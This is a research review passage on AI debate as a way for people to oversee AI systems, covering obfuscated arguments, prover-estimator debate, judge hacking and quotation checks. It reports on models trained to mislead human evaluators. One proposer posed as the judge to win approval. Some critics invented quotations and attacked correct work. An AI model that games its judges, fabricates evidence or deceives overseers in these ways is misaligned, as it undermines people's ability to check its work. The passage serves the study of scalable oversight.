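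Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to succeed, because Bob could explain that factoring is hard, so his failure to find an error is no evidence that there isn't one. They are more worried about arguments that look like ordinary reasoning. In the physics debates, they found they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. The honest arguments were long and fragile too. Two of them had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

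Errors in long arguments can be hard to locate partly because experts don't always reach an answer by the steps they would need to show a layperson. A physicist may use concepts learned from many similar problems to see at once that an answer is wrong. To convince a judge who lacks those concepts, the physicist has to defend a much longer argument, and the concepts may not help find an error in the opponent's argument. A commenter suggested letting the honest side argue that the opponent's whole approach was suspicious. The reply was that this suspicion may be a feeling based on experience, for example that one way of setting up a problem will get messy, which is hard to justify in a debate.

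These findings come from debates between people, some of whom were deliberately looking for weaknesses in the rules. Barnes and Christiano hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. So it is uncertain how often trained AI debaters would use obfuscated arguments, but the strategy is simple enough that they might well learn it in training.

### Requiring the whole argument

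One reply is to make Alice write out her entire argument in steps small enough for anyone to check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) studies this approach. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater, whereas the 2018 theory limited only the judge's.

Alice writes down every step of a computation, including any that rely on human judgment, and the judge checks only the step that Bob says is wrong. If the computation has T steps, the honest side's work grows roughly in proportion to T log T, only a little faster than the computation's length, while the number of human judgments does not depend on T. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

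This solves the 100-step example if the steps are small. Bob checks all 100, finds the wrong one, and shows it to the judge. Alice can't hide an error in a step Bob can't check, because the rules don't allow such steps.

The disadvantage is the length of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only answers that a person could have verified by reading a complete argument, however long that took. If each of Alice's 100 steps needs 100 smaller steps, and each of those needs 100 more, she has to write a million. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how an AI system may have a short argument that another AI system could follow, while the version a person could judge is too long for either to write. Recursive debate was attractive because it explores only a small part of that longer version.

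Human judgment also varies, and the 2023 paper's second method allows for this. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning and excludes one because of a flaw in its methods. She has to predict what share of people would agree that the flaw is there, say three-quarters. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her prediction.

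The number of judgments now grows with K², where K measures how much small changes in human answers can affect the final result. In a chain of 100 human judgments that must all be favourable, lowering the chance of each by a small amount lowers the chance of the conclusion by up to about 100 times as much, so K is about 100 and K² is about 10,000. Checking all 100 steps would take less work. The method saves effort only when the conclusion doesn't depend too heavily on individual judgments, and the later replies to obfuscation have the same restriction.

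### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read to be sure of reaching the right verdict. For a computation made of s elementary steps, each combining two earlier results, it is at most

log₂(s) + 3.

Bob needs log₂(s) bits to say which of the s steps is wrong. The judge then reads three more bits: Alice's result for that step and the two results it was based on. For 100 steps, rounding up, the total is 7 + 3 = 10 bits, and for a million steps it is 23. The judge can't manage with many fewer bits. If the answer depends on all n bits of input, the judge has to read at least log₂(n) bits, and choosing at random which bits to read hardly reduces that number.

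In theory, then, the judge's reading time need not limit debate. But the result, like the 2018 proof, assumes that Bob can always find the wrong step. In the obfuscated example, he would name a sound step 99 times in 100, and in those cases the judge would read ten bits and rule for the false conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debaters with realistic limits could keep the judge's reading this short.

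### Prover-estimator debate

In their 2025 proposal, Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to keep the short path of recursive debate without requiring Bob to locate the error. With Alice as the prover and Bob as the estimator, the debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes, and Alice receives a small opening reward that is larger the more Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
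2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A computer draws a set of true and false values at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the main claim would follow. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
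5. Alice chooses the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most mistaken, and the debate continues with that one.
6. At the end, the judge rules on the last subclaim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict, and in which direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise each round, so Bob loses more by being caught late than he could have gained by lying earlier.

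Here, Alice has to find an error in Bob's probabilities, whereas in ordinary recursive debate Bob has to find the error in Alice's argument. If neither knows where her argument goes wrong, Bob can express that uncertainty in his probabilities, and Alice can't reliably exploit it.

In the 100-step example, Bob says that the conclusion is certainly false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that each step has a 99% chance of being right. These estimates fit together, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. She then picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If the step is right, she gains 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If it is the wrong one, she loses 0.99. On average she gets

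0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

She also forgoes the opening reward, which she would have received for answering truthfully. The obfuscated argument no longer pays.

### Why a sound argument can lose

Now suppose that all 100 steps are right and Bob is lying. He gives the same estimates as before. Whichever step Alice picks, the judge confirms it and she gains only 0.01. Bob was completely wrong about the conclusion, but he spread the lie across all 100 steps, so each estimate is almost correct.

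The guarantee therefore requires stability. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε can change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. In the 100-step chain, a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certainly false, so ρ is 100. If two-thirds of the papers in a field support a result, ρ is only 4 for the claim that most of them support it. Bob would have to cast doubt on about a quarter of the supporting papers to overturn that majority, and Alice could easily expose this.

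With one round of subclaims, the opening reward for a right answer is 1/ρ², or 0.0625 if the rules are set for ρ = 4.

| Alice's sound argument | Bob saves by lying | Bob pays when the judge rules |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of 99 papers agree | 0.0625 | about 0.26 |
| All 100 steps must hold | 0.0625 | 0.01 |

Lying leaves Bob worse off in the first case but better off in the second. Setting ρ to 100 would make him honest in both, but it would also reduce the reward for a right answer to 0.0001, and training would need a very large number of debates to learn from such a weak signal.

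The guarantee has two parts. If Alice answers every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can secure at least the full reward for a right answer, whatever Bob does. If she gives wrong answers, some Bob with only moderately more computing power can hold her average reward down to roughly that full reward multiplied by her share of right answers. The second part holds even for unstable arguments. Without stability, the method rejects some true answers but doesn't start rewarding false ones, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not for safety.

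The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would find him. It constructs him by repeatedly comparing his estimates with the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. Bob also has to be a good response to the particular Alice he faces, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating him several times for each update to Alice. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a false answer to some of them.

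Alice can't put all 100 steps to Bob at once either, because the bound on the computing power he needs contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 64 for q = 2, but about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for q = 100. She could instead split the argument in half seven times, but the instability would remain. Each split has ρ = 2 because both halves must be right, and over seven rounds this multiplies to 128.

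### Sampling the evidence

In 2026, Li and colleagues found a simpler method that works for the same kinds of argument. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob may object that the conclusion depends too delicately on them, and if a calculation confirms this, Alice loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that one. He doesn't have to know or estimate whether any subclaim is true.

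Suppose Alice claims that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a result, when at most half do. She must be misrepresenting at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she cites. Bob therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her with a single random pick, and at least about a 94% chance in ten independent attempts. In general, his chance in one debate is at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds and ρ is 4 in this example. With 99 items of evidence at each of three levels, Alice's argument would rest on nearly a million final claims, but Bob would still have at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer in one debate.

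This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and following the rules honestly is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. That should make training easier, although Li and colleagues didn't train any models.

They also proved that no method can do much better if it can get human judgments only by asking for them one at a time. For the 100-step chain, Bob and the judge together would have to check at least 90 steps to be right 95% of the time. The proof covers the worst case, in which nothing indicates where the error is. A real debater might have some idea where mistakes are likely, as an experienced programmer does when reviewing code. If Bob could narrow the error down to ten steps, his chance of finding it would rise from 1% to 10%.

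The same restriction appears in *How to Avoid Debate* (Li et al., 2026), in which a single AI system, with no opponent, proves its work to the judge. One version requires the result to hold even if a small fraction of the human judgments are wrong, while another assumes that those judgments have a special mathematical structure.

How serious the restriction is depends on what kinds of argument important questions need. Li and colleagues think it reasonable to distrust a conclusion that rests on many uncertain judgments and would fail if any one of them were wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most fragile arguments are mathematical, in which case developers could require proofs that a program such as Lean can check and use debate for the rest. Barnes and Christiano were less hopeful, because they believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are either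 short enough or robust enough. Their physics debates give this view some support, since the honest arguments were fragile even though they weren't formal proofs.

### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in a version of prover-estimator debate, using questions about long texts from QuALITY. Each debate was about whether a particular answer was correct. The prover and estimator both started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and larger commercial models judged the debates.

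Guan and Hou trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 or 0). An estimator that always outputs 50% scores 0.25. They updated the estimator at every training step and the prover, by reinforcement learning, at every fifth step, roughly in line with the theory's recommendation.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without clearly improving. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days for 120 training steps. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator kept giving probabilities near 50% even though it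 had access to the text.

Guan and Hou conclude that the rewards the theory prescribes don't reliably produce the behaviour it predicts when models learn by gradual adjustment. This is plausible, but the models may have been too weak to break down a question sensibly, and the judge's noisy verdicts gave them little to learn from. Guan and Hou's measurements don't support their other claim, that the debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, because the prover hardly changed and so can't have learned to exploit anything.

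The experiment didn't test obfuscation. The debates were short and had no planted hidden errors, and Guan and Hou didn't measure whether the prover obfuscated. They also trained the estimator on correctness labels for its subclaims, whereas in the original method its only reward is the opposite of the prover's. A developer overseeing a stronger system would usually lack such labels. Guan and Hou don't think the result refutes the theory. They propose training the estimator on clear, well-formed subclaims until its probabilities are reliable, then testing it against long arguments with hidden errors.

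## What happens when AI systems are trained to win over a judge

The models that Guan and Hou trained hardly changed, so their runs couldn't show what a model learns when only winning earns a reward. Other training runs have changed models a great deal. A model can win more verdicts by being right more often, or by getting the judge to accept more of its wrong answers. If a is the share of its answers that are right, t the share of right answers the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, then its approval rate is

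a × t + (1 − a) × f.

The hope behind debate is that an opponent keeps f low, so that solving more problems becomes the easier way to win.

### Training without an opponent

Ordinary approval training can increase f even when nobody intends it to. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models on QuALITY questions and on programming problems. On QuALITY, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and a second model, fitted to people's verdicts on such arguments, supplied the reward. Then 35 freelancers who could read the story had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Training hardly improved the model's accuracy. But on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that the freelancers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Their overall error rate rose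 from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

A pilot study had shown that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so for the programming problems Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. After training, the error rate of their student evaluators rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained model wrote programs that passed the evaluators' tests but were partly wrong, and its code was harder to read. On QuALITY, it learned to select or invent misleading evidence.

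The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the effect might be weaker with careful judges. But the models had learned to satisfy an imitation of human judgment, and what they learned also misled human evaluators who took no part in the training.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a more extreme case, with a model as the judge. Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without an answer key, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Over two rounds, the share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Accuracy was this low because Zhou had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning.

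Out of every 100 answers, about 20 were right, and the judge accepted nearly all of these from the start. Of the roughly 80 wrong answers, it accepted about 51 before the model's training and 72 afterwards. The model could gain much more approval only by solving more problems or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Solving more problems was difficult in this setup. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward and kept everything else the same, accuracy rose by only about 3 points.

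The errors also misled judges that were not used in the training. A Llama model accepted 57% of the wrong answers, up from 48%, and a Gemma model accepted 92%, up from 76%. Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma all had to agree, they accepted 55%. Training against all three at once raised that share to 73%.

Zhou removed almost all of the problem by making the judge write down its own answer before assessing the model's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain. But this remedy helps least when the judge can't do the task. The judge in this test could solve 93% of the problems on its own. On harder programming problems, the same rule slightly widened the gap between approval and correctness for the smallest judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

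### Early debate training

In 2023, Anthropic published an early attempt to train language models to debate. Two copies of a model based on Claude 2 each wrote one argument about a QuALITY story hidden from the judge, without seeing the other's argument. Each debater's reward depended on how strongly the judge preferred its answer. Training made the debaters more persuasive, since later versions beat earlier ones, but stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. Training the judge on correct answers at the same time, however, raised its accuracy on new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%.

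*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported a clearer gain in 2024. Researchers at New York University trained a small Llama 3 model to debate stories that the judge, a GPT-4 Turbo model first tuned on human verdicts, could not see. As the debaters improved, the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate, although the researchers had not rewarded the debaters for its accuracy or trained it on their debates. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

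The two kinds of training produced different arguments. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it did before training. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, though that drop was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. An untrained GPT-4o also judged the arguments. Debaters that did well with one judge did well with the other (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was 0.51. The consultants seem to have partly learned what worked on one particular judge.

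The debaters' replies to each other made little difference to the judge's accuracy, which was 77% after a debate and 75% after reading two consultants' cases side by side. The researchers suggest that the opponent helped mainly during training, when an unsupported argument had to compete with a better-supported one. This depends on the judge having evidence it can trust, which the verified quotations provided.

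### Google DeepMind's training runs

In their 2026 runs, Kenton and colleagues hid nothing from the judge. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. In the baseline runs, the judge saw only the proposer's solution. A further run used the answer key as the reward, to show how much the model could learn.

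Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less related to the truth. The proposer had learned to add comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic, and by the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments also became more superficial, shrinking from 3,000 words to 500.

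With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the baseline and the answer key, or 45%, though the gain is small in absolute terms. Kenton and colleagues caution that their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

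They consider it more important that the accuracy lasted. On tasks without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training there. The accuracy may have lasted partly because training was slower, since the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and spent only about half of each batch on solutions. Slower training is a less obvious explanation for the higher peak.

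One of their side results suggests why models learn to hack the judge so easily. A model trained with the answer key did noticeably better on its training problems than on new ones, but the gap was much smaller for a model trained to please the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems. A trick that works on one problem may therefore work on almost all of them, which would give persuasion an advantage over learning to answer correctly.

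In another test, they instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. Apparently, the proposer could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a deliberate error. They call this a relatively mild test, though, and a goal acquired in training could be harder to remove than an instruction.

### How the critic learned to win

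The results in the table depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. They later penalised critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits kept training stable, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

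The 150-word limit applied to critiques and rebuttals but not to the proposer's solution, so it saved the judge time and also offset the critic's advantage of seeing the solution first and choosing an attack to suit it. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, and without that explanation, the judge may reward a wrong solution.

Even with the limits, the critic was not honest. Its usual prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because it earned a reward only when the judge rejected the solution. Some of its objections identified steps the proposer had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real, and these seldom won a majority of the judge's eight votes.

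The critic behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic invented quotations, falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and wrote in capitals, and the judge often believed it. Giving the proposer a rebuttal made the weakened judge's verdicts more reliable, raising its accuracy almost to the level the ordinary judge reached without a rebuttal. A rebuttal did not improve the ordinary judge's verdicts. This is better evidence for the value of replies than most debates without training have produced, although the rebuttals also used capitals and accusations.

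Kenton and colleagues then tested whether the critic could have done better. They trained it with the answer key while keeping the proposer fixed. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well, but when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from. Either way, the result casts doubt on the assumption that a judge will recognise a sound refutation.

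### A critic that attacked correct work

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with another team's concurrent training runs, in which the critic did much more damage. That team trained Qwen3-30B as both proposer and critic on competition problems from MATH, an easier set, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The critic spoke once in one version, while in the other the proposer could reply and the critic then had a final turn.

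The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With debate, it ended up between the accuracy from training on the judge's verdict alone and that from training on the answer key. But in the longer version, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. Sometimes it agreed that a solution was right, then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

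When Qwen3-30B also served as the judge, the same change happened more slowly. That judge was almost perfect on these problems from the start, so debate had little to improve, and all the training methods gave similar accuracy. These results come from a single random seed, and the team put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts. They are therefore better evidence of what a critic can learn than of how much debate helps.

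### Why answers can improve while verdicts get worse

A model can still learn to solve problems from a judge who rejects so much correct work, because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the higher-scoring ones. The proposer's learning depends on how much more often the judge accepts a right solution than a wrong one, which is t − f.

Suppose 80% of solutions are right. The table compares an ordinary judge, a judge whose critic attacks everything, and a judge the proposer has learned to persuade.

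| Situation | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Verdicts that are correct | Advantage of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 50% | 82% | 40 points |
| Critic attacks everything | 30% | 5% | 43% | 25 points |
| Proposer persuades the judge | 95% | 90% | 78% | 5 points |

The judge in the second row is wrong more than half the time, but it is still six times as likely to accept a correct solution as an incorrect one. The judge in the third row is right 78% of the time, but the proposer learns almost nothing about mathematics from its verdicts.

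A dishonest critic can therefore be less harmful than a persuasive proposer. Google DeepMind's plan relies on this, because only the proposer's first answer matters after training. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible regardless of the truth, and they accept that the critic may lie.

This reasoning wouldn't hold if the judge believed every attack equally, because right and wrong solutions would then fare the same and the proposer would have nothing to learn from. Something like this probably caused the collapse in the runs without word limits. The proposer might also learn to write solutions that are hard to attack instead of correct ones. The same model played both roles in these runs, so training that improved its solutions also taught it to bluff as a critic. Neither team tested whether the bluffing spreads to other tasks.

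The verdicts themselves also matter in some uses of debate. A developer who runs debates after training to decide whether to trust a particular answer needs a judge who accepts correct work, so the judge in the second row would be useless for this purpose.

### Selecting arguments instead of training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same kind of pressure without changing any model's weights. For each of 28 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500 per problem. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the chance that each solution was right. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the proposer drew several solutions and submitted the one most likely to win, while the critic drew several critiques and chose the most damaging.

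With ten draws, for example, the proposer would submit the judge's favourite of the 50 solutions about 18% of the time (1 − (49/50)¹⁰). More draws mean more pressure to persuade. Khan and colleagues had used a similar method, but they measured the judge's accuracy, whereas Arcadia Alignment measured how often the chosen solution was right.

On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. With an ordinary critic added, the same selection raised accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised it further. On visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic, and a rebuttal helped there too. On formal proofs in Lean, a critic reduced judge hacking but a rebuttal lowered accuracy. Giving the proposer more room to think worked better than debate on the proofs but worse on the other two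 tasks.

Making the critic stronger had almost no effect on average. A commenter's follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. This suggests that much of the benefit came from a steadier score rather than from a contest between opponents.

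A stronger critic did help on problems where it could work out an input that made the program fail. In an example from Arcadia Alignment, a program was supposed to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network. After a weak critique, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. According to a stronger critique, the program gave 6 instead of the correct 4 for three points in a row with the walk starting in the middle, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

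The correct value is 5, because it takes one step to reach either end and then four more on average to reach the other. The program was wrong, so the judge reached the correct verdict, but it relied on a miscalculated counterexample. A critic that can win with a faulty calculation might also persuade the judge that a correct program is wrong.

### Reconciling the three 2026 studies

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. When Google DeepMind's critic had no word limit, it dominated the game much as the other team's critic did.

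Differences in the judge and the problems probably explain much of the rest. Google DeepMind's ordinary judge worked through the solution and the critique step by step, and the critic's quibbles rarely persuaded it. Emphatic language persuaded Llama 3.1 8B, and it also persuaded Google DeepMind's judge once that judge could no longer reason.

The easier problems may also have encouraged false objections. According to Kenton and colleagues, the other team's model had largely mastered them before training, which led the team to artificially limit the model's reasoning. A critic that faces mostly correct solutions can win most of its debates only by attacking correct work. Harder problems give it more real errors to find. The critic in the untrained debates run by Elasky and colleagues could agree with correct work, but a critic rewarded only for rejections must object even to correct work to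 earn a reward.

The finding that a stronger critic adds little is harder to reconcile with Google DeepMind's results. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that training against a fixed critic worked no better than training with none. They concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer, whereas Arcadia Alignment found a fixed critic sufficient.

The strength of the pressure may explain this. Selecting among 50 solutions treats each problem separately, whereas reinforcement learning can find a trick on one problem and use it on all the others, as Google DeepMind's proposer did when it posed as the judge. A fixed critic might therefore withstand selection but fail under reinforcement learning. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks that spread across problems, and that a stronger critic might matter more once the proposer has begun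 to exploit the ordinary one.

The evidence so far suggests that pressure to persuade a judge helps wrong answers more than right ones when no opponent argues back, because right answers usually start with more approval and so have less to gain. An opponent can change that, but only if its attacks hurt wrong answers more than right ones. In the Google DeepMind runs, this required a judge able to check the mathematics and a strict limit on the critic. All three studies used tasks with checkable answers, so none shows whether an opponent can have the same effect on research or policy questions, where a judge has less to check.

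### The capability gap and the quality of the judge

If stronger systems learn to exploit judges faster than judges improve, even a well-balanced debate will eventually fail. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how oversight depends on the capability gap between the overseer and its opponent. They had language models of different strengths play four oversight games and rated each model separately in the two roles. In debates on TruthfulQA questions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, while on a fourth neither side's rating changed much with capability.

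They then calculated the chance that oversight succeeds when the overseen system is 400 Elo points stronger than its overseer in general ability, a gap at which the stronger player wins about 91% of ordinary contests. They assumed that developers could bridge the gap in stages, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the three other games, which included finding a backdoor hidden in a program. Debate would still fail almost half the time, and the success rates fall further for stronger systems. Nobody trained these debaters to win, so the estimate leaves out tricks they could learn from training.

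In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to win a judge's approval for their answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The models had no opponent. Eight judges supplied the reward, in 12 pairings of model and judge. Approval rose wherever Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on new problems rose by no more than 4 points in any pairing.

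In both comparisons Wang had chosen in advance, the judge with the larger capability lead over the model was fooled sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if the capability gap determined how quickly judges are fooled. In one, the 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the smallest model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over a larger model. After about 26 training steps, the smallest model fooled the 3-billion judge on half of the wrong answers that judge could initially reject. The 7-billion judge reached the same point after about 90 steps.

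The final extent of hacking depended more on how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start than on the capability gap. Wang measured this initial ability as the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, and its correlation with the final extent of hacking was −0.69. However, with only 12 pairings, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations. Almost all the judges were also at least as large as the model they judged, whereas scalable oversight is meant for the opposite case.

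Judges of similar size differed widely. The table shows three judges that supplied the reward for the smallest model, with thresholds set so that each initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% |

Llama and OLMo started almost equally reliable on wrong answers and ended 13 points apart. A developer choosing a judge would therefore learn more from a trial training run on problems with known answers than from the judge's size or initial error rate.

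## Rules about evidence: quotations, fact checks and truthfulness

Judges are easiest to exploit when they have no way to check the debaters' claims, so some debate rules give them evidence that neither debater can alter. The simplest kind is the verified quotation, which the more successful experiments with stories hidden from the judge relied on.

### What a quotation check establishes

In Khan and colleagues' debates, each debater marked the passages it claimed to be quoting. A program converted each quotation and the story to lower case, removed the punctuation, and searched the story for the same run of words. If it found a match, it labelled the quotation verified.

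The label shows only that those words occur in the story in that order. Because the program ignores punctuation, it would accept "No survivors were found" as a quotation of "No, survivors were found". *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a stricter check that keeps the punctuation and rejects quotations of a single word or fewer than eight characters.

A genuine quotation can also mislead. Suppose the question is whether Captain Reyes ordered the crew to open an airlock, and the hidden story contains these lines:

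> "I gave the order," said Reyes. It was what the company had paid him to say.

The dishonest side quotes "I gave the order", and the program verifies the quotation. The honest side then quotes the next sentence, which the program also verifies, and the confession looks much weaker. The correction took ten words, compared with four for the misleading quotation. The dishonest side can still reply that people are sometimes paid to say true things, so the honest side may need another passage, perhaps one in which Reyes is asleep when the airlock opens.

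The context is harder to restore if it comes thousands of words later, because the honest side has to realise that the two passages are connected. Sometimes there is nothing to quote, as when a debater needs to show that a story never mentions bounty hunters. Khan and colleagues reviewed the wrong verdicts in their debates and found that the right answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of them and depended on large inferences beyond the text in 14%.

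Debaters could also waste the judge's time by complaining about missing context that makes no difference. A useful test, from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), is whether adding the context would change the verdict on the claim. The sentence about the company's payment would change it, but a description of Reyes's uniform would not.

A second check could compare the quotation with the claim it is meant to support. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a model checks medical claims this way, looking for any that overstate the quotation or add to it. Such a check would catch a debater who quoted "I gave the order" as proof that Reyes had planned the crime for weeks. But the model treats the quotation as the only evidence, so it would probably accept the simpler claim that Reyes gave the order.

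The rules in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* go further by requiring an auditing model to confirm that it has checked the context and that the quotations cover the whole claim. If no finding passes, the system gives no verdict. This could catch the false confession, but only if the auditor is reliable. In a debate, the opponent does similar checking. It has a strong incentive to find the missing sentence, but also an incentive to complain when nothing important is missing.

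### How much debate owes to quotations

Khan and colleagues tested how much quotations matter by letting the debaters use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The debaters and the judge were all GPT-4-Turbo. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because the side defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate with quotations alone, so the arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. Similarly, Parrish and colleagues' readers had done best with excerpts and no arguments.

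In a survey of Khan and colleagues' human judges, 13 of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotations to decide. Model judges sometimes accepted even unverified quotations, despite instructions not to.

But quotations can't explain the whole advantage of debate over consultancy, because consultants could quote too. In the sessions Michael and colleagues ran with human participants, consultants quoted more new text per round (402 characters) than the two debaters did together (362). By the end, consultants had revealed 5.8% of the average story and debaters 3.5%. Yet judges learned about nine times as much per round from a debate, measured by how far their probabilities moved towards the right answer. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it, even if no quotation supports it.

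The evidence on debate without quotations is less clear. When Khan and colleagues hid nothing from the judge and used the same model as debaters and judge, debate did worse than the best method without debate on nine of ten standard tests. Kenton and colleagues likewise found little or no benefit from debate on most tasks without a hidden article. But these tests removed both the quotations and the judge's need for information, so they can't separate the two effects. The experiment with arguments alone is more informative because it kept the story hidden. It suggests that much, but not all, of debate's success on hidden stories depends on evidence the debaters can't fake.

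### Evidence without a source text

Khan and colleagues expect useful forms of debate to rest on some kind of verifiable evidence, and suggest trusted publications, simulators for mathematics, and experimental data for physics. In programming, a critic can name an input that makes a program fail, and anyone can run the program to check. Such an input is in some ways better evidence than a quotation, because it proves the program wrong regardless of context.

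For factual disputes, debaters could cite published sources. Rahman and colleagues had debaters mark their evidence and give its web address. A program could confirm that a page contains the quoted words, but the page may be wrong. In the reading experiments, the story settles the question by definition, whereas a debater searching the web can choose among many contradictory sources. Developers would need to decide in advance which sources count and allow the opponent to challenge them.

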